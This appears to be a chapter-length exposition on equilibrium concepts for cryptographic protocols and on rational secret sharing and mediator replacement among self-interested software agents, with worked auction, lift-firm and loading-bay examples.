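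An agent can change this by bidding a million dollars. Suppose its firm values the engine at $70,000 and the strongest rival values it at $90,000. The agent wins and pays $90,000, a loss of $20,000. But the opened commitment is now the strongest rival's, and undoing the shuffle would reveal who that is. If that information is worth R dollars, the deviation gains εR − 20,000 dollars on average. With ε at 2^−100, the deviation is profitable only if R exceeds about 2.5 × 10^34. Nobody has that much money, but the definition of Nash equilibrium does not limit payoffs, so truthful bidding is no longer an equilibrium when R is large enough.

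### Repairs that fall short

An obvious repair is to consider only strategies that an efficient program can carry out. Cryptography makes little sense in a game without this restriction. Gradwohl, Livne and Rosen illustrate this in *Sequential Rationality in Cryptographic Protocols* with a two-move game. The first player picks a string x and sends f(x), where f is a one-way permutation, a rearrangement of all n-bit strings that is easy to compute and infeasible to reverse. The second player wins by naming x. A second player with unlimited computation wins in every Nash equilibrium, but one limited to efficient programs wins with only negligible probability.

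Limiting players to efficient programs isn't enough by itself, because there may be no best efficient program. Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2015), in *Computational Extensive-Form Games*, point out that for every program there may be another that runs slightly longer and does slightly better. For example, a guessing agent can always try one more guess. In that case, a stability test that requires a best reply would reject every strategy.

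The analyst could forgive small gains. In an ε-Nash equilibrium, no player can gain more than a fixed amount ε by deviating. (This ε is a sum of money, unlike the probability in the auction.) A computational Nash equilibrium combines the two ideas. Fuchsbauer, Katz and Naccache, in *Efficient Rational Secret Sharing in Standard Communication Networks*, write the condition in one line. For every player i and every efficient deviation σ′_i,

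u_i(σ′_i, σ_−i) ≤ u_i(σ) + negl(k),

where k is the key length and negl is a negligible function.

Computational Nash equilibrium works well as long as payoffs stay bounded. Halpern and colleagues prove that if a game with real cryptography faithfully represents some fixed ideal game, every Nash equilibrium of the ideal game has a matching computational Nash equilibrium in the real one. The payoffs in a fixed game are also fixed, so a negligible chance of winning one is worth a negligible amount. If a 128-bit secret protected $15,000, an attacker who could test 2^80 candidates would gain about 5 × 10^-11 dollars on average.

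This correspondence holds in only one direction, because the real game can have equilibria that the ideal game lacks. In an example from the same paper, two players each earn 1 if they choose the same bit, and the first seals its choice before the second chooses. With a perfect envelope, a first player that tosses a fair coin gets a match half the time. With a real commitment, it can toss the coin and then build the commitment from a key that the second player already knows, so the second player reads the bit and matches it every time. Two colluding bidders could signal to each other this way, through commitments that look properly sealed, and an analyst who studied only the ideal auction would miss it.

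Computational Nash equilibrium, which ignores only negligible gains, fails when payoffs grow with the key. If the prize for guessing a k-bit number is 2^(k+2) dollars, each guess an agent tests is worth $4 on average, whatever the key length, and $4 is not negligible. Ignoring gains up to a fixed ε also fails. If ε is $5, a protocol is unstable as soon as an agent can test two guesses. If ε is $5,000, a protocol can count as stable even though an agent could reliably steal $4,999.

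Testing candidates takes work, so perhaps the payoffs in the game should account for it. *Algorithmic Rationality* (Halpern and Pass, 2014) has each player choose a program, and the player's payoff depends on both what the program does and how much computation it uses. In one example, a player must say whether a long number is prime. A right answer earns $2, a wrong answer costs $1,000, and declining to answer earns $1. If computation is free, the player should always work out the answer. Otherwise the player should decline once the number is so long that working out the answer costs more than the extra dollar it would earn, as a sensible person surely would.

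A game can have no equilibrium if players' payoffs are reduced for the computation they use. Suppose that in rock-paper-scissors, 1 is deducted from a player's payoff for using a program that always makes the same move, and 2 for using a program that randomises. Before the deduction, a random strategy's expected payoff is an average of the payoffs of its moves, so at least one of those moves does as well or better, and its deduction is smaller. So nobody would randomise in equilibrium, but if both players make fixed moves, at least one of them would gain by switching to another move. *Algorithmic Rationality* and *Sequential Equilibrium in Computational Games* (2014) both report that an equilibrium is guaranteed under suitable conditions if there is no extra deduction for randomising.

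The analyst also has to know what computation costs each player, and has wide freedom in choosing the figures. Halpern and Pass acknowledge that a high enough charge on every alternative can make any computable strategy look optimal. They defend such charges as realistic when the recommended program is free to download and any other program takes effort to write, and they justify ignoring small gains in the same way. That argument is weaker for AI agents that can write their own code with little effort. Realistic charges also would not make the guessing game stable, since a test that adds $4 to the average payoff costs far less than a cent.

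A more promising repair is to use a test from cryptography, under which a deviation with a higher average payoff would count only if an efficient program could distinguish its payoffs from those of compliance. This deals with the guessing agent that tests candidates first, because its payoffs look exactly like those of an agent that doesn't. But the test gives the wrong answer in the fire-engine auction. Overbidding has a higher average payoff when R is enormous, and any program can distinguish a loss of $20,000 from a payoff of zero. The test would therefore reject truthful bidding, even though the only observable difference is that the overbidder loses money.

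### Pseudo-Nash equilibrium

Pseudo-Nash equilibrium, a definition from 2025, solves this by asking whether a deviation would look better, and not merely different, to someone who played the game a feasible number of times. For a game with key length κ, let X̄ be a player's average payoff over m independent plays in which it complies, and Ȳ its average over m plays in which it deviates. Compliance dominates the deviation if, for every constant c ≥ 1, there is a larger constant d such that, with m = κ^d and all sufficiently long keys,

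Pr[Ȳ ≥ X̄] − Pr[X̄ ≥ Ȳ] < 1/κ^c.

A set of strategies is a pseudo-Nash equilibrium if no player has an efficient deviation that does better than compliance noticeably more often than it does worse.

With a 128-bit key and d = 3, the comparison covers 128³ plays, or about two million. An agent that declines to guess averages exactly zero. An agent that pays $1 per guess averages −$1 unless it wins at least once, which happens with probability about 2^−107. The left side of the formula is therefore almost exactly −1, and declining dominates guessing even though guessing has the higher expected payoff. In the auction, the overbidder averages −$20,000 in all but a negligible fraction of comparisons, so truthful bidding passes the test.

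In a fixed game with bounded payoffs, pseudo-Nash and Nash equilibrium are the same. Sample averages approach the true averages as the number of plays grows, so any real advantage eventually becomes detectable. A deviation that reliably gains one cent therefore breaks a pseudo-Nash equilibrium, though an ε-Nash equilibrium might allow it. Pseudo-Nash and Nash equilibrium differ only when payoffs depend on the key length, as the prize does in the guessing game.

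The definition does not let an analyst dismiss every rare event. An accident whose probability stays at one in a million however long the keys are is not negligible, and with enough plays it will affect the averages. The definition concerns all sufficiently long keys, so it does not guarantee that any particular length is long enough. For a deployed system, the analyst still has to multiply the attacker's best chance of success by the prize, as in the $15,000 example.

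### Swapping ideal cryptography for real cryptography

The definition's main advantage is a replacement theorem. Suppose some strategies form a pseudo-Nash equilibrium in a game where the players use an ideal tool, such as a perfect envelope or a perfectly random shuffle. Suppose also that a real protocol securely implements that tool when any one party is corrupt, as defined by the earlier comparison with a trusted party. Then the same strategies, with the protocol in place of the tool, form a pseudo-Nash equilibrium of the real game.

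The proof is by contradiction. If an efficient deviation showed a noticeable gain in the real game, the simulator from the security proof would turn it into a deviation in the ideal game with indistinguishable results. Payoffs are easy to compute from results, so they would be indistinguishable too. The ideal deviation would then also show a noticeable gain, because otherwise comparing sample averages of the payoffs would efficiently distinguish the two games. But the ideal game was in equilibrium, so no such deviation exists.

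In the fire-engine auction, a game theorist can therefore assume a perfect shuffle when proving that truthful bidding is stable, and leave the real shuffle to a cryptographer. The theorem covers only deviations by a single player, so it doesn't apply to the coalitions discussed in the previous section.

The theorem is also limited to protocols whose security rests on assumptions about the world, such as that factoring is hard, and does not extend in general to those that assume something about behaviour, such as that most participants are honest. Blockchains, shared records maintained by many computers called miners, depend on assumptions about behaviour. Suppose a miner earns $100 for finishing a task within an hour and $40 for finishing it later, and that rushing costs $80. With a perfect shared record, the miner would take its time, since it would net $40 rather than $20. But the blockchain's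 own timestamps measure the hour, and miners can manipulate them in some protocols. The miner can then work slowly and still collect the $100, a deviation that the ideal game does not contain.

A better definition is unlikely to remove this limit completely. Whether most miners are honest depends on their payoffs, unlike whether factoring is hard. An analyst who assumes an honest majority to simplify the game therefore assumes part of the behavior the game is meant to predict. For the five auction servers in the earlier example, the analyst would have to show separately that a majority has no reason to cheat.

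### Threats that nobody would carry out

All the tests so far compare complete strategies chosen before play begins, so in a protocol with several rounds they can accept strategies that rely on threats nobody would carry out. Suppose two agents can complete a deal worth $15,000 to each. Agent A must first publish a record of its actions, which costs it $1,000, and the protocol tells agent B to walk away if A does not. A earns $14,000 if it complies and nothing if it skips the record and B walks away. B never has to act on its instruction while A complies, so it gains nothing by changing it, and the strategies are a Nash equilibrium.

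Suppose A skips the record, and the missing record costs B $1,000. B can walk away with nothing or continue and earn $14,000, so a rational B continues and A earns the full $15,000. B's instruction was an empty threat, meaning one that a player would not want to carry out when the time came. *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games* (2026) calls these non-credible threats a significant limitation of Nash equilibrium in sequential games.

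Strategies are sequentially rational if, at every point that play could reach, including points it would never reach if everyone complied, each player's remaining plan is its best choice given its beliefs. When players can see all earlier moves, the standard version is subgame-perfect equilibrium, which requires the strategies to form a Nash equilibrium after every possible sequence of moves. Sequential equilibrium extends the idea to hidden moves by specifying what each player believes about them. B's instruction to walk away fails both tests.

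Neither notion carries over easily to cryptography. Once a player has received a particular message f(x), a very short program with x already written into it gives the right answer. Gradwohl and colleagues observe that every efficient program fails on most messages, even though for each message some efficient program succeeds. Therefore, no efficient program can be optimal after every message.

A test of stability is too weak if it requires good play only after almost all messages. Gradwohl and colleagues change the payoffs of their two-move game so that both players earn 2 if both send the all-zero message, and both lose 2 if exactly one does. Otherwise the second player earns 1 for finding x and loses 1 for failing, and the first player gets the opposite. If both choose at random among the other messages, the first player almost always earns 1. The first player could earn 2 by sending zero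 instead, because the second player would then prefer to answer with zero. The second player's plan to answer at random after a zero is therefore an empty threat, but the test doesn't rule it out, because zero is only one of 2^n messages.

To address this problem, Gradwohl and colleagues propose the threat-free Nash equilibrium, in which no player faces an empty threat. Roughly, a player faces an empty threat if it could raise its payoff by deviating at some point, provided that play from then on contains no empty threats. The definition allows poor play at points that no player would profit by reaching, so players can satisfy it without breaking the cryptography. It covers two-player games, mostly ones in which the players take turns.

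Halpern and colleagues handle more players by grouping together situations that an efficient player cannot tell apart, such as receiving a commitment to 0 and receiving a commitment to 1. In their computational sequential equilibrium, each player's plan must be close to the best choice for each group as a whole. They prove that a sequential equilibrium of the ideal game carries over to the real one if players remember what they have seen and done. An analyst can therefore look for empty threats in the ideal game, where they are much easier to find. For games that the same players repeat many times, *The Truth Behind the Myth of the Folk Theorem* (Halpern, Pass and Seeman, 2013) defines a version of subgame-perfect equilibrium for computationally limited players and gives an efficient way to find one, assuming that secure public-key encryption exists.

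### Which test to use

Fuchsbauer and colleagues developed two further tests, for secret sharing among self-interested players, that guard against problems Nash equilibrium permits even without threats. A Nash equilibrium allows deviations that leave a player no worse off, so an agent could choose among equally good messages to pass secret signals. The first test, a computational version of strict Nash equilibrium, rules this out by requiring that every detectable deviation make the deviator worse off. The second, stability with respect to trembles, requires that complying remain the best choice even if the other party behaves arbitrarily with some small probability.

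The right test depends mainly on how large the payoffs can be and on whether players can react to one another:

| Situation | Suitable test | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed payoffs, no cryptography | Nash equilibrium | Coalitions and empty threats |
| Real cryptography, bounded payoffs | Computational Nash equilibrium | Extra equilibria that the ideal game lacks |
| Real cryptography, payoffs that grow with the key length | Pseudo-Nash equilibrium | Security that depends on honest behaviour |
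| Computing costs comparable to the stakes | Nash equilibrium with a charge for computation | Unknown costs, and games with no equilibrium |
| Several rounds, with penalties or a right to quit | Computational sequential equilibrium, or threat-free Nash equilibrium for two players | Beliefs about hidden moves |
| Messages that could carry secret signals | Computational strict Nash equilibrium | Deviations that nobody can detect |
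| Other parties that may make mistakes | Stability with respect to trembles | Mistakes more frequent than the test allows |
| Coalitions or agents with unknown aims | (k,t)-robust equilibrium | Agents that share a model and fail together |

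## Getting self-interested agents to reveal their shares

Secret sharing works only if the holders reveal their shares when the secret is needed, but a holder that would benefit from being the only one to know the secret may prefer to withhold its share. Halpern and Teague (2004), in *Rational Secret Sharing and Multiparty Computation*, asked how to design an exchange that such holders would complete. The answer also matters for secure multiparty computation, because many of its protocols keep the result in shares until the parties reveal them in the last step.

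Suppose three lift firms jointly pay a surveyor to estimate what the town's lifts will cost to maintain next year. The surveyor splits the estimate into three shares, all of which are needed to recover it, signs each share so that nobody can pass off a false one, and gives one to each firm's agent. An agent earns $10,000 if it alone learns the estimate, $6,000 if all three learn it, and $1,000 if nobody does. These payoffs fit Halpern and Teague's assumptions that an agent prefers learning the secret to not learning it and, beyond that, prefers that as few others as possible learn it.

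### Why each agent keeps its share

If the agents send their shares at the same moment in a single round, each one faces these payoffs:

| What the other two agents do | Payoff from revealing | Payoff from withholding |
|---|---|---|
| Both reveal | 6 | 10 |
| One reveals | At most 1, because the silent agent learns the estimate alone | 1 |
| Neither reveals | 1 | 1 |

Withholding weakly dominates revealing: it never does worse and sometimes does better. Lowering the threshold doesn't help much. If any two shares were enough to recover the estimate, it would be a Nash equilibrium for every agent to reveal, since one agent's silence wouldn't change who learns it. But withholding would still weakly dominate, because when exactly one other agent reveals, an agent that stays silent learns the estimate and keeps it from the one that revealed.

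Spreading the exchange over several rounds lets agents punish a cheat by refusing to continue, but the threat fails if everyone knows which round is the last. Suppose there are ten rounds. Nobody can punish silence in round ten, so no agent sends anything useful then. Nobody can punish silence in round nine either, because the others will be silent in round ten anyway. The same reasoning, called backward induction, shows that agents will also stay silent in round eight and every earlier round.

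Halpern and Teague proved that this argument rules out every protocol with a commonly known limit on its length. Their proof repeatedly deletes weakly dominated strategies until none is left in which an agent reveals a share. The proof is harder than the intuition suggests, because withholding a share weakly dominates revealing it only if withholding does strictly better against some surviving strategy of the other agents, and each deletion might remove that strategy. They extended the result to secrets that agents can release piece by piece, and to multiparty computation. All the multiparty computation protocols that were standard at the time had a known limit, as did every protocol they could find for exchanging secrets fairly.

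### A protocol with three coins

The agents will cooperate only if they can't tell when the exchange will end. Halpern and Teague achieved this with coins that land heads with probability α:

1. The surveyor gives each agent a fresh signed share of the estimate.
2. Each agent privately tosses its coin and writes 1 for heads or 0 for tails. It then picks two bits at random whose sum is odd for heads and even for tails, and sends one to each of the other agents. Neither bit alone reveals anything about the coin.
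3. The agents sit in a circle, so each has a left and a right neighbour. Each agent adds its own coin to the bit that came from its right, and tells its left neighbour only whether the sum is odd or even. The left neighbour already holds the other bit from the same coin, so it can work out whether the other two agents' coins match, and nothing more.
4. An agent sends its share to the others if its own coin shows heads and the other two coins match.
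5. If all three shares arrive, everyone learns the estimate. If the three coins show an even number of heads and no agent sends a share, or an odd number and exactly one does, the surveyor issues new shares and the agents start again. Any other result proves that someone cheated, and the agents stop for good.

An agent due to send its share knows that the other two agents' coins match, but not whether they are heads or tails. If both are heads, the other two agents also send their shares, and an agent that withholds its own learns the estimate alone. If both are tails, the others expect one share, notice that it is missing and stop. The chance of two heads, given that the coins match, is α²/(α² + (1 − α)²). With fair coins this is one half, so withholding earns ½ × 10 + ½ × 1 = 5.5 on average, less than the 6 from complying.

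Without the matching rule, one agent could learn all three shares while the others did not, even if every agent were honest. If each agent sent its share whenever its coin landed heads, then two heads and a tail would leave the agent with tails holding all three shares and the others only two. Under the matching rule, honest agents send no shares, one share or three, never two. Each attempt uses new shares, so a single share sent in an earlier attempt is useless.

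The drawback is that the exchange is slow, because each attempt takes five rounds and succeeds only if all three coins land heads. With fair coins, one attempt in eight succeeds, so the exchange takes 40 rounds on average. If learning the estimate alone were worth 100 instead of 10, α would have to be below about 0.187, and the average would rise to roughly 760 rounds.

### Real and fake rounds that look alike

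*Rational Secret Sharing, Revisited* (Gordon and Katz, 2006) gives a simpler design that also works for two agents, which Halpern and Teague had claimed was impossible. The impossibility proof assumed that the dealer sends only valid shares of the secret, but Gordon and Katz let the dealer also send shares of an invalid value.

In each round, the dealer shares the true secret with probability β, and otherwise shares a value that could not be the secret. The agents broadcast their shares simultaneously. The exchange ends if the shares yield a possible secret and continues to the next round if they yield an impossible value. If an agent withholds its share and the others can't recover the secret without it, the others never send anything again.

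For example, suppose two agents are to learn an estimate between 0 and 9, and arithmetic is modulo 11, so that 10 can serve as the fake value. In a real round with the estimate 7, the dealer might use the line 7 + 3x, which gives the agents 10 and 2. In a fake round it might use the flat line through 10, which gives them 10 and 10. The first agent receives 10 in both cases and cannot tell from its share which kind of round it is in, so the probability of a real round is still β when it decides whether to send.

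Let U⁺ be an agent's payoff for learning the secret alone, U its payoff when everyone learns it, and U⁻ its payoff when nobody does. An agent that withholds gets U⁺ if the round is real and U⁻ if it is fake, so it does better to comply if

U > β × U⁺ + (1 − β) × U⁻, or equivalently β < (U − U⁻)/(U⁺ − U⁻).

With payoffs of 10, 6 and 1, β must be below 5/9, and an exchange with β just under that limit takes about two rounds on average. If being the only one to learn the secret is worth 100, the limit falls to 5/99 and the average rises to about 20 rounds, compared with 760 for the three coins. The calculation is the same in every round because the number of fake rounds so far doesn't change the chance that the next one is real.

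Both designs need a dealer who issues new shares in every round, but a surveyor available to do that could simply announce the estimate. Gordon and Katz removed the need for this dealer by having the agents run a secure multiparty computation at the start of each round. The computation takes their original signed shares as input, randomly determines whether the round is real, and gives each agent a new share. This works in principle, but they acknowledge that it is inefficient.

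### When the payoffs are guesses

The condition on β depends on payoffs that the designer may not know. Asharov and Lindell point out in *Utility Dependence in Correct and Fair Rational Secret Sharing* that an agent may not know even its own payoffs, and may gain by misstating them. Suppose a designer believes that learning alone is worth 10 and sets β to ½. If learning alone is worth 12 instead, withholding earns 6.5 on average and the exchange fails.

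The designer can leave a margin, because the only drawback of a smaller β is a longer exchange. With β at 1/20, the exchange takes 20 rounds on average and is stable as long as learning alone is worth less than 101. With β at 1/1,000, it takes 1,000 rounds on average and is stable as long as learning alone is worth less than 5,001. That many rounds is practical for programs that exchange a message in a few milliseconds, so the designer can usually choose β using a generous upper bound on the value of learning alone.

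With only two agents, every design needs a bound. Asharov and Lindell proved that the expected number of rounds must exceed 1/(8√b), where b is the limit on β from the earlier condition and U⁻ now means the payoff when only the other agent learns the secret. In each round, an agent could stop just before sending its own message. To keep that unprofitable, the message it has just received can raise its chance of knowing the secret only slightly above the other agent's, so both agents' chances must rise in small steps. A larger prize requires smaller steps and therefore more rounds. No protocol with a fixed expected length can work for every prize, even if the agents send their messages simultaneously.

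If the payoff for being the only agent to learn the secret is a million, and the other payoffs are still 6 and 1, the bound requires at least 56 rounds on average, while Gordon and Katz's protocol takes about 200,000.

With three or more agents, Asharov and Lindell avoided the problem, provided that an agent stops caring how many others know the secret once one of them does. The dealer shares the secret and a random mask so that recovering either takes all three agents, and shares the masked secret so that any two can recover it. The agents first reveal the mask. They then reveal their shares of the secret one after another, so the last agent learns the secret before revealing its own share and can stay silent. Neither of the other two can now be the only one that knows, so each can earn at most 6. They recover the masked secret using fake rounds with β at ½. Withholding earns each of them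 at most ½ × 6 + ½ × 1 = 3.5, however large the prize for being the only one to know. The journal version, *Utility dependence in correct and fair rational secret sharing* (2011), reports a single protocol for several parties that works for all payoffs growing no faster than a polynomial in the key length and takes a constant expected number of rounds.

A designer can also be wrong about what kind of payoffs the agents have. Desmedt and Slinko (2019), in *Realistic versus Rational Secret Sharing*, object that Halpern and Teague's assumptions suit a treasure map, which is worth more to each holder if fewer people can read it, but not a decision that affects everyone. Suppose any three of five council members can unlock the funds for a project worth 5 to each member, and revealing a share lowers a member's payoff by 1. There is an equilibrium in which exactly three reveal their shares. If one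 of the three withheld, that member would get 0 instead of 4, and a fourth member who revealed would lose 1 without changing the outcome. These members therefore don't need fake rounds. They may also have good reason to withhold, since a member who thinks the project harmful is supposed to be able to refuse. An analyst should therefore ask what the secret is for before treating withholding as cheating.

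### When one agent has to send first

Gordon and Katz's protocol fails if one agent can read the other's message before sending its own. That agent would combine the two shares, see whether the round was real, and send nothing if it was. Simultaneous messages are hard to arrange on an ordinary network. Having both agents commit to their shares first doesn't solve the problem, because the agent that opens its commitment second can refuse to do so after seeing the other's share.

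Kol and Naor, in *Games For Exchanging Information*, hid which round is the last by giving two agents shares of different lengths. Each share is a list of possible secrets, and the true secret is the first entry that appears only on the longer list. In each round, the agents announce their next entries in an order that the dealer has drawn at random. Neither knows whether its list is the longer one, so the agent with the longer list can't tell which entry is true and has to keep announcing. In the decisive round, that agent goes first and the other has nothing left to announce, so both learn that the entry just announced is the secret.

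The agent with the short list could bluff by inventing another entry. The dealer therefore attaches a check to every entry. An invented entry has only a tiny probability of passing, so no agent can gain more than a small amount by deviating. Kol and Naor proved that two agents who take turns cannot have an exact Nash equilibrium. *Scalable Mechanisms for Rational Secret Sharing* (Dani, Movahedi and Saia, 2012) achieves an exact equilibrium for three or more agents with private channels between them. In its protocol, an agent that forges an entry after learning the secret can't stop the others from learning it too.

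Fuchsbauer and colleagues made the exchange practical on ordinary networks by letting agents learn that a round was real only after it had ended. In their two-agent protocol, the dealer acts only once. It secretly picks which round will be real and gives each agent a key that generates one number per round, which the other agent can check but cannot predict. It also gives each agent a copy of the secret, masked by the number that the other agent will generate in the real round. The agents take turns sending their numbers, and each uses the number it receives to unmask its copy, which gives it a candidate for the secret. The candidate is correct only in the real round, and a signal in the next round confirms it, so by the time either agent knows that it has the secret, the other has it too.

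An agent might instead stop early and guess, so Fuchsbauer and colleagues replace U⁻ in the condition on β with the average payoff from a random guess. This makes almost no difference if the secret is one of 40,000 bids. But if it is one of ten values, and being the only one to learn it is worth 100, the average payoff from guessing is 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 1 = 10.9. Complying pays only 6, so no value of β makes the exchange stable.

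Fuchsbauer and colleagues also give a version of their protocol for asynchronous networks, where messages can arrive late and out of order. Halpern and Teague had conjectured that no protocol could work in such networks, and Desmedt and Slinko later proved a form of the conjecture. In their proof, the agent that moves last only gives information away, so it would rather not move. This result does not contradict the asynchronous protocol, because Desmedt and Slinko assume that an agent can recognise the move that ends the game, whereas Fuchsbauer and colleagues hide the real round from the agents until it is over.

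Kol and Naor had a more basic objection to relying on cryptography here. After enough rounds, an agent could break the keys and read the secret without help. That round is effectively the last, so by backward induction agents have no reason to share in any earlier round either. The argument is valid for agents that pursue every gain, however small. But with β at 1/20, an exchange has about a 5 × 10⁻²³ chance of lasting even 1,000 rounds, and breaking the keys would take vastly longer. Stability tests that ignore negligible gains, such as the pseudo-Nash equilibrium defined in *Pseudo-Equilibria* (Psomas, Terzoglou and colleagues, 2025), are not affected by what would happen so late.

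When agents take turns, one may also be tempted to quit early, which in both Kol and Naor's protocol and the one by Fuchsbauer and colleagues leaves the other with a false secret. If a lift firm would earn 6 from a completed exchange but 8 if its rival prepared a bid from a false estimate, it would quit in the first round. Asharov and Lindell add fake rounds that the second sender knows are fake. If the first sender quits in one of these, the second discards the value. To add enough fake rounds, the designer has to know how much an agent gains by misleading its rival, and Asharov and Lindell proved that two agents who take turns cannot avoid this dependence.

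### Secrets that an agent can recognise

Fake rounds deter cheating only while agents can't identify them, and outside information can reveal which rounds are fake. Suppose the secret is the password to a file that both agents hold. When they take turns, the second sender can try each candidate on the file before replying, and stop replying once one opens it. Fuchsbauer and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol fails in this case and that the failure is unavoidable when agents do not send simultaneously.

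Simultaneous messages restore the guarantee, since each agent has to send its message before it has a candidate to test. A relay that held the messages until both arrived would have the same effect, but the agents would have to trust it. The designer might also be able to share something the agents can't test, such as the survey's estimate instead of the password to the survey file.

Outside information can do harm even if it never identifies a round, because it makes punishment a weaker deterrent. If an agent's own rough estimate is worth 5 to it, the limit on β falls from 5/9 to (6 − 5)/(10 − 5) = 1/5. If the estimate is worth 6, the agent can gain from the exchange only by cheating, and no value of β will work.

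### Finding failures between software agents

The last round of an exchange between software agents is often set in a configuration file, where it is easy to miss. A step cap, spending limit or deadline ends the exchange just as a rule in the protocol would, and an agent that knows about it can reason backwards from it. With β at 1/20 and a cap of 20 steps, honest agents would reach the final step 38% of the time. The designer should either raise the cap until the chance of reaching it is negligible, or choose it at random and keep it secret from the agents.

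Retry rules are just as dangerous, because programmers often treat a missing message as a network fault and carry on, which removes the punishment that makes agents comply. Suppose β is ½ and an agent tolerates three missing shares, sending its own in each new round. Its rival can then withhold for four rounds, and at least one of them is real with probability 15/16, so withholding earns about 9.4 instead of 6. A safe program may resend its old message any number of times, but must not send a share for a new round until the missing one arrives. Similarly, each agent in the asynchronous protocol waits for the others' messages before it moves on. An agent must also not be able to restart under a new name with a clean record, since that would remove the punishment too.

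The analyst should then look for anything that differs between real and fake rounds before the agents send, such as the length of a share or the time the dealer's program takes to make it. Extra participants can also expose the real round. Fuchsbauer and colleagues note that if three shares are enough but four agents take part, two colluding agents can wait for the other two to send and check whether all four points fit one curve. They always do in the real round and almost never do in a fake one. To prevent this, Fuchsbauer and colleagues have the dealer prepare a separate exchange for each possible number of participants, so that every active agent's share is necessary. Kol and Naor's lists lack this protection. In their version for larger groups, two agents with the same owner can compare lists during the exchange, and if one list is shorter, they can learn the secret before the decisive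 round.

If the dealer kept a record of which rounds were real, past exchanges can be used to test whether agents recognised them. When agents can't tell the rounds apart, or the network loses their messages, silences should fall in real rounds only as often as expected by chance. With β at 1/20, that is about 2 silences in 40. If 10 of the 40 fall in real rounds, which would happen by chance about once in 50,000 such records, some agent has almost certainly found a way to recognise the real round.

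## Replacing a trusted mediator with a protocol

When agents exchange shares, they reveal a result that already exists. A mediator has a harder job, because it makes a random choice and tells each agent only part of it. To do without a trusted mediator, the agents must produce both the choice and the private advice by exchanging messages.

Suppose the agents of two delivery firms want the same loading bay at nine each morning. Each either gives way or dares, which makes this a game of chicken, with different payoffs from the earlier one:

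| | Other gives way | Other dares |
|---|---|---|
| Give way | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| Dare | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

### What the mediator adds

Without a mediator, the agents can randomise independently. If the other agent gives way with probability p, giving way earns 6p + 2(1 − p) = 4p + 2 on average, and daring earns 7p. These are equal when p is ⅔, so in the symmetric equilibrium each agent gives way two times in three. They then collide one morning in nine, and each earns an average of 14/3, or about 4.67.

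A mediator that picks each of the three collision-free outcomes with equal probability raises the average payoff to (6 + 2 + 7)/3 = 5. An agent told to give way knows that the other is equally likely to have been told to dare or to give way, so it expects ½ × 6 + ½ × 2 = 4 from obeying and ½ × 7 + ½ × 0 = 3.5 from daring. An agent told to dare earns 7 by obeying and 6 by giving way.

Since obeying is strictly better in both cases, the mediator can raise the probability that both give way, and the agents will still obey. Suppose it chooses each of the two outcomes in which only one agent gives way with probability q, and the outcome in which both do with probability 1 − 2q. An agent told to give way would gain 1 by daring if the other also gives way, and lose 2 if the other dares. It obeys as long as 2q is at least 1 − 2q, so q can fall to ¼. Each agent then averages ½ × 6 + ¼ × 2 + ¼ × 7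 = 5.25. Including collisions can't raise this average, because both agents get 0 in a collision and the risk of one weakens an agent's reason to obey an instruction to dare. Hubáček, Nielsen and Rosen (2013), in *Limits on the Power of Cryptographic Cheap Talk*, map all the payoffs that a mediator can achieve in this game, and the highest equal payoffs are 5.25 each.

As in the earlier game, the improvement depends entirely on the advice being private, because an agent that knew both had been told to give way would dare. With public advice, the agents can only choose among the equilibria they already had. Alternating between the two lopsided equilibria gives each agent an average of 4.5, which is worse than mixing independently.

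### Why two agents can't just talk it over

Cheap talk consists of messages that don't directly affect payoffs or commit anyone to an action. A cheap-talk protocol implements a mediator if it produces the same distribution of joint actions and following it is an equilibrium. Two agents with unlimited computing power can't implement the 5.25 mediator this way, however long they talk.

This is because both agents see every message, so they end the conversation with the same transcript, and anything still undecided depends on coins that each tosses alone. If both might still dare, they will sometimes collide, which the mediator never allows. So every transcript must commit at least one agent to giving way. The other can work this out and dare, so the protocol fails on the mornings when both should give way. Abraham, Dolev and Halpern (2018), in *Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient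 Mediators*, turn this argument into a proof that even a close approximation is impossible in a similar game of chicken.

*The Value of Mediation in Long Cheap Talk* (Arieli, Geffner and Tennenholtz, 2023) studies games in which an informed sender tries to influence a receiver's decision. If the receiver has only two actions, a mediator can't raise either party's best equilibrium payoff above what a long conversation achieves, though it may help a third party whom the decision affects. With three actions, a mediator can make both better off than conversation alone would. It is worth checking which case applies before building anything to replace a mediator.

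### Drawing the advice under encryption

Limits on computing power let two agents keep secrets from each other even though both see the same transcript. *A Cryptographic Solution to a Game Theoretic Problem* (Dodis, Halevi and Rabin, 2000) uses this to replace the mediator in any two-player game. For the loading bay, the agents first agree on a list of four pairs of moves. The peaceful pair appears twice and each lopsided pair once, so drawing uniformly at random from the list gives the right probabilities. One agent is the preparer and the other is the chooser.

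1. **Permute and encrypt.** The preparer shuffles the pairs, encrypts all eight moves separately under its own public key, and sends them in shuffled order. It also gives a zero-knowledge proof that they contain the agreed list.
2. **Choose.** The chooser picks one of the four positions at random.
3. **Blind.** The chooser takes the preparer's encrypted move at that position, changes its appearance without changing its content, and sends it back with a proof that it came from the list.
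4. **Decrypt.** The preparer decrypts this and learns its own move. It then reveals all four of the chooser's moves in shuffled order, with the random numbers it used to encrypt them. The chooser reads the move at its chosen position and encrypts it again to check that it matches.
5. **Punish.** If either agent stops or fails a check, the other plays whatever holds the offender to the lowest payoff it can be forced to accept.

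Without blinding, the preparer would recognise the ciphertext and know which pair the chooser had picked. ElGamal encryption, one suitable scheme, makes blinding easy. Real keys are hundreds of digits long, but suppose for illustration that all arithmetic is modulo 23, the preparer's secret key is 3, and its public key is 2³ = 8. To encrypt the number 4, which stands for "dare", the preparer picks a random exponent, say 2, and computes (2², 4 × 8²), or (4, 3) after taking remainders. The chooser picks its own exponent, say 5, and multiplies the two parts by 2⁵ and 8⁵, which gives (13, 2). This looks unrelated to (4, 3), but the preparer can still decrypt it by dividing the second part by the cube of the first. The cube of 13 leaves remainder 12, and since 12 × 4 = 48 leaves remainder 2, the answer is 4.

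Revealing all four of the chooser's moves leaks no extra information, because the chooser already knew that its side of the list contained "give way" three times and "dare" once. Two of the three "give way" entries belong to the peaceful pair, but the shuffle hides which ones. A chooser that drew "give way" therefore believes that the preparer will give way with probability ⅔, as it would after hearing from the mediator.

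The protocol needs little communication or computation. Dodis and colleagues count five messages and about 1.5 × n × k blinding operations for a list of n pairs and a security parameter k. For the loading bay, that is 768 operations if k is 128.

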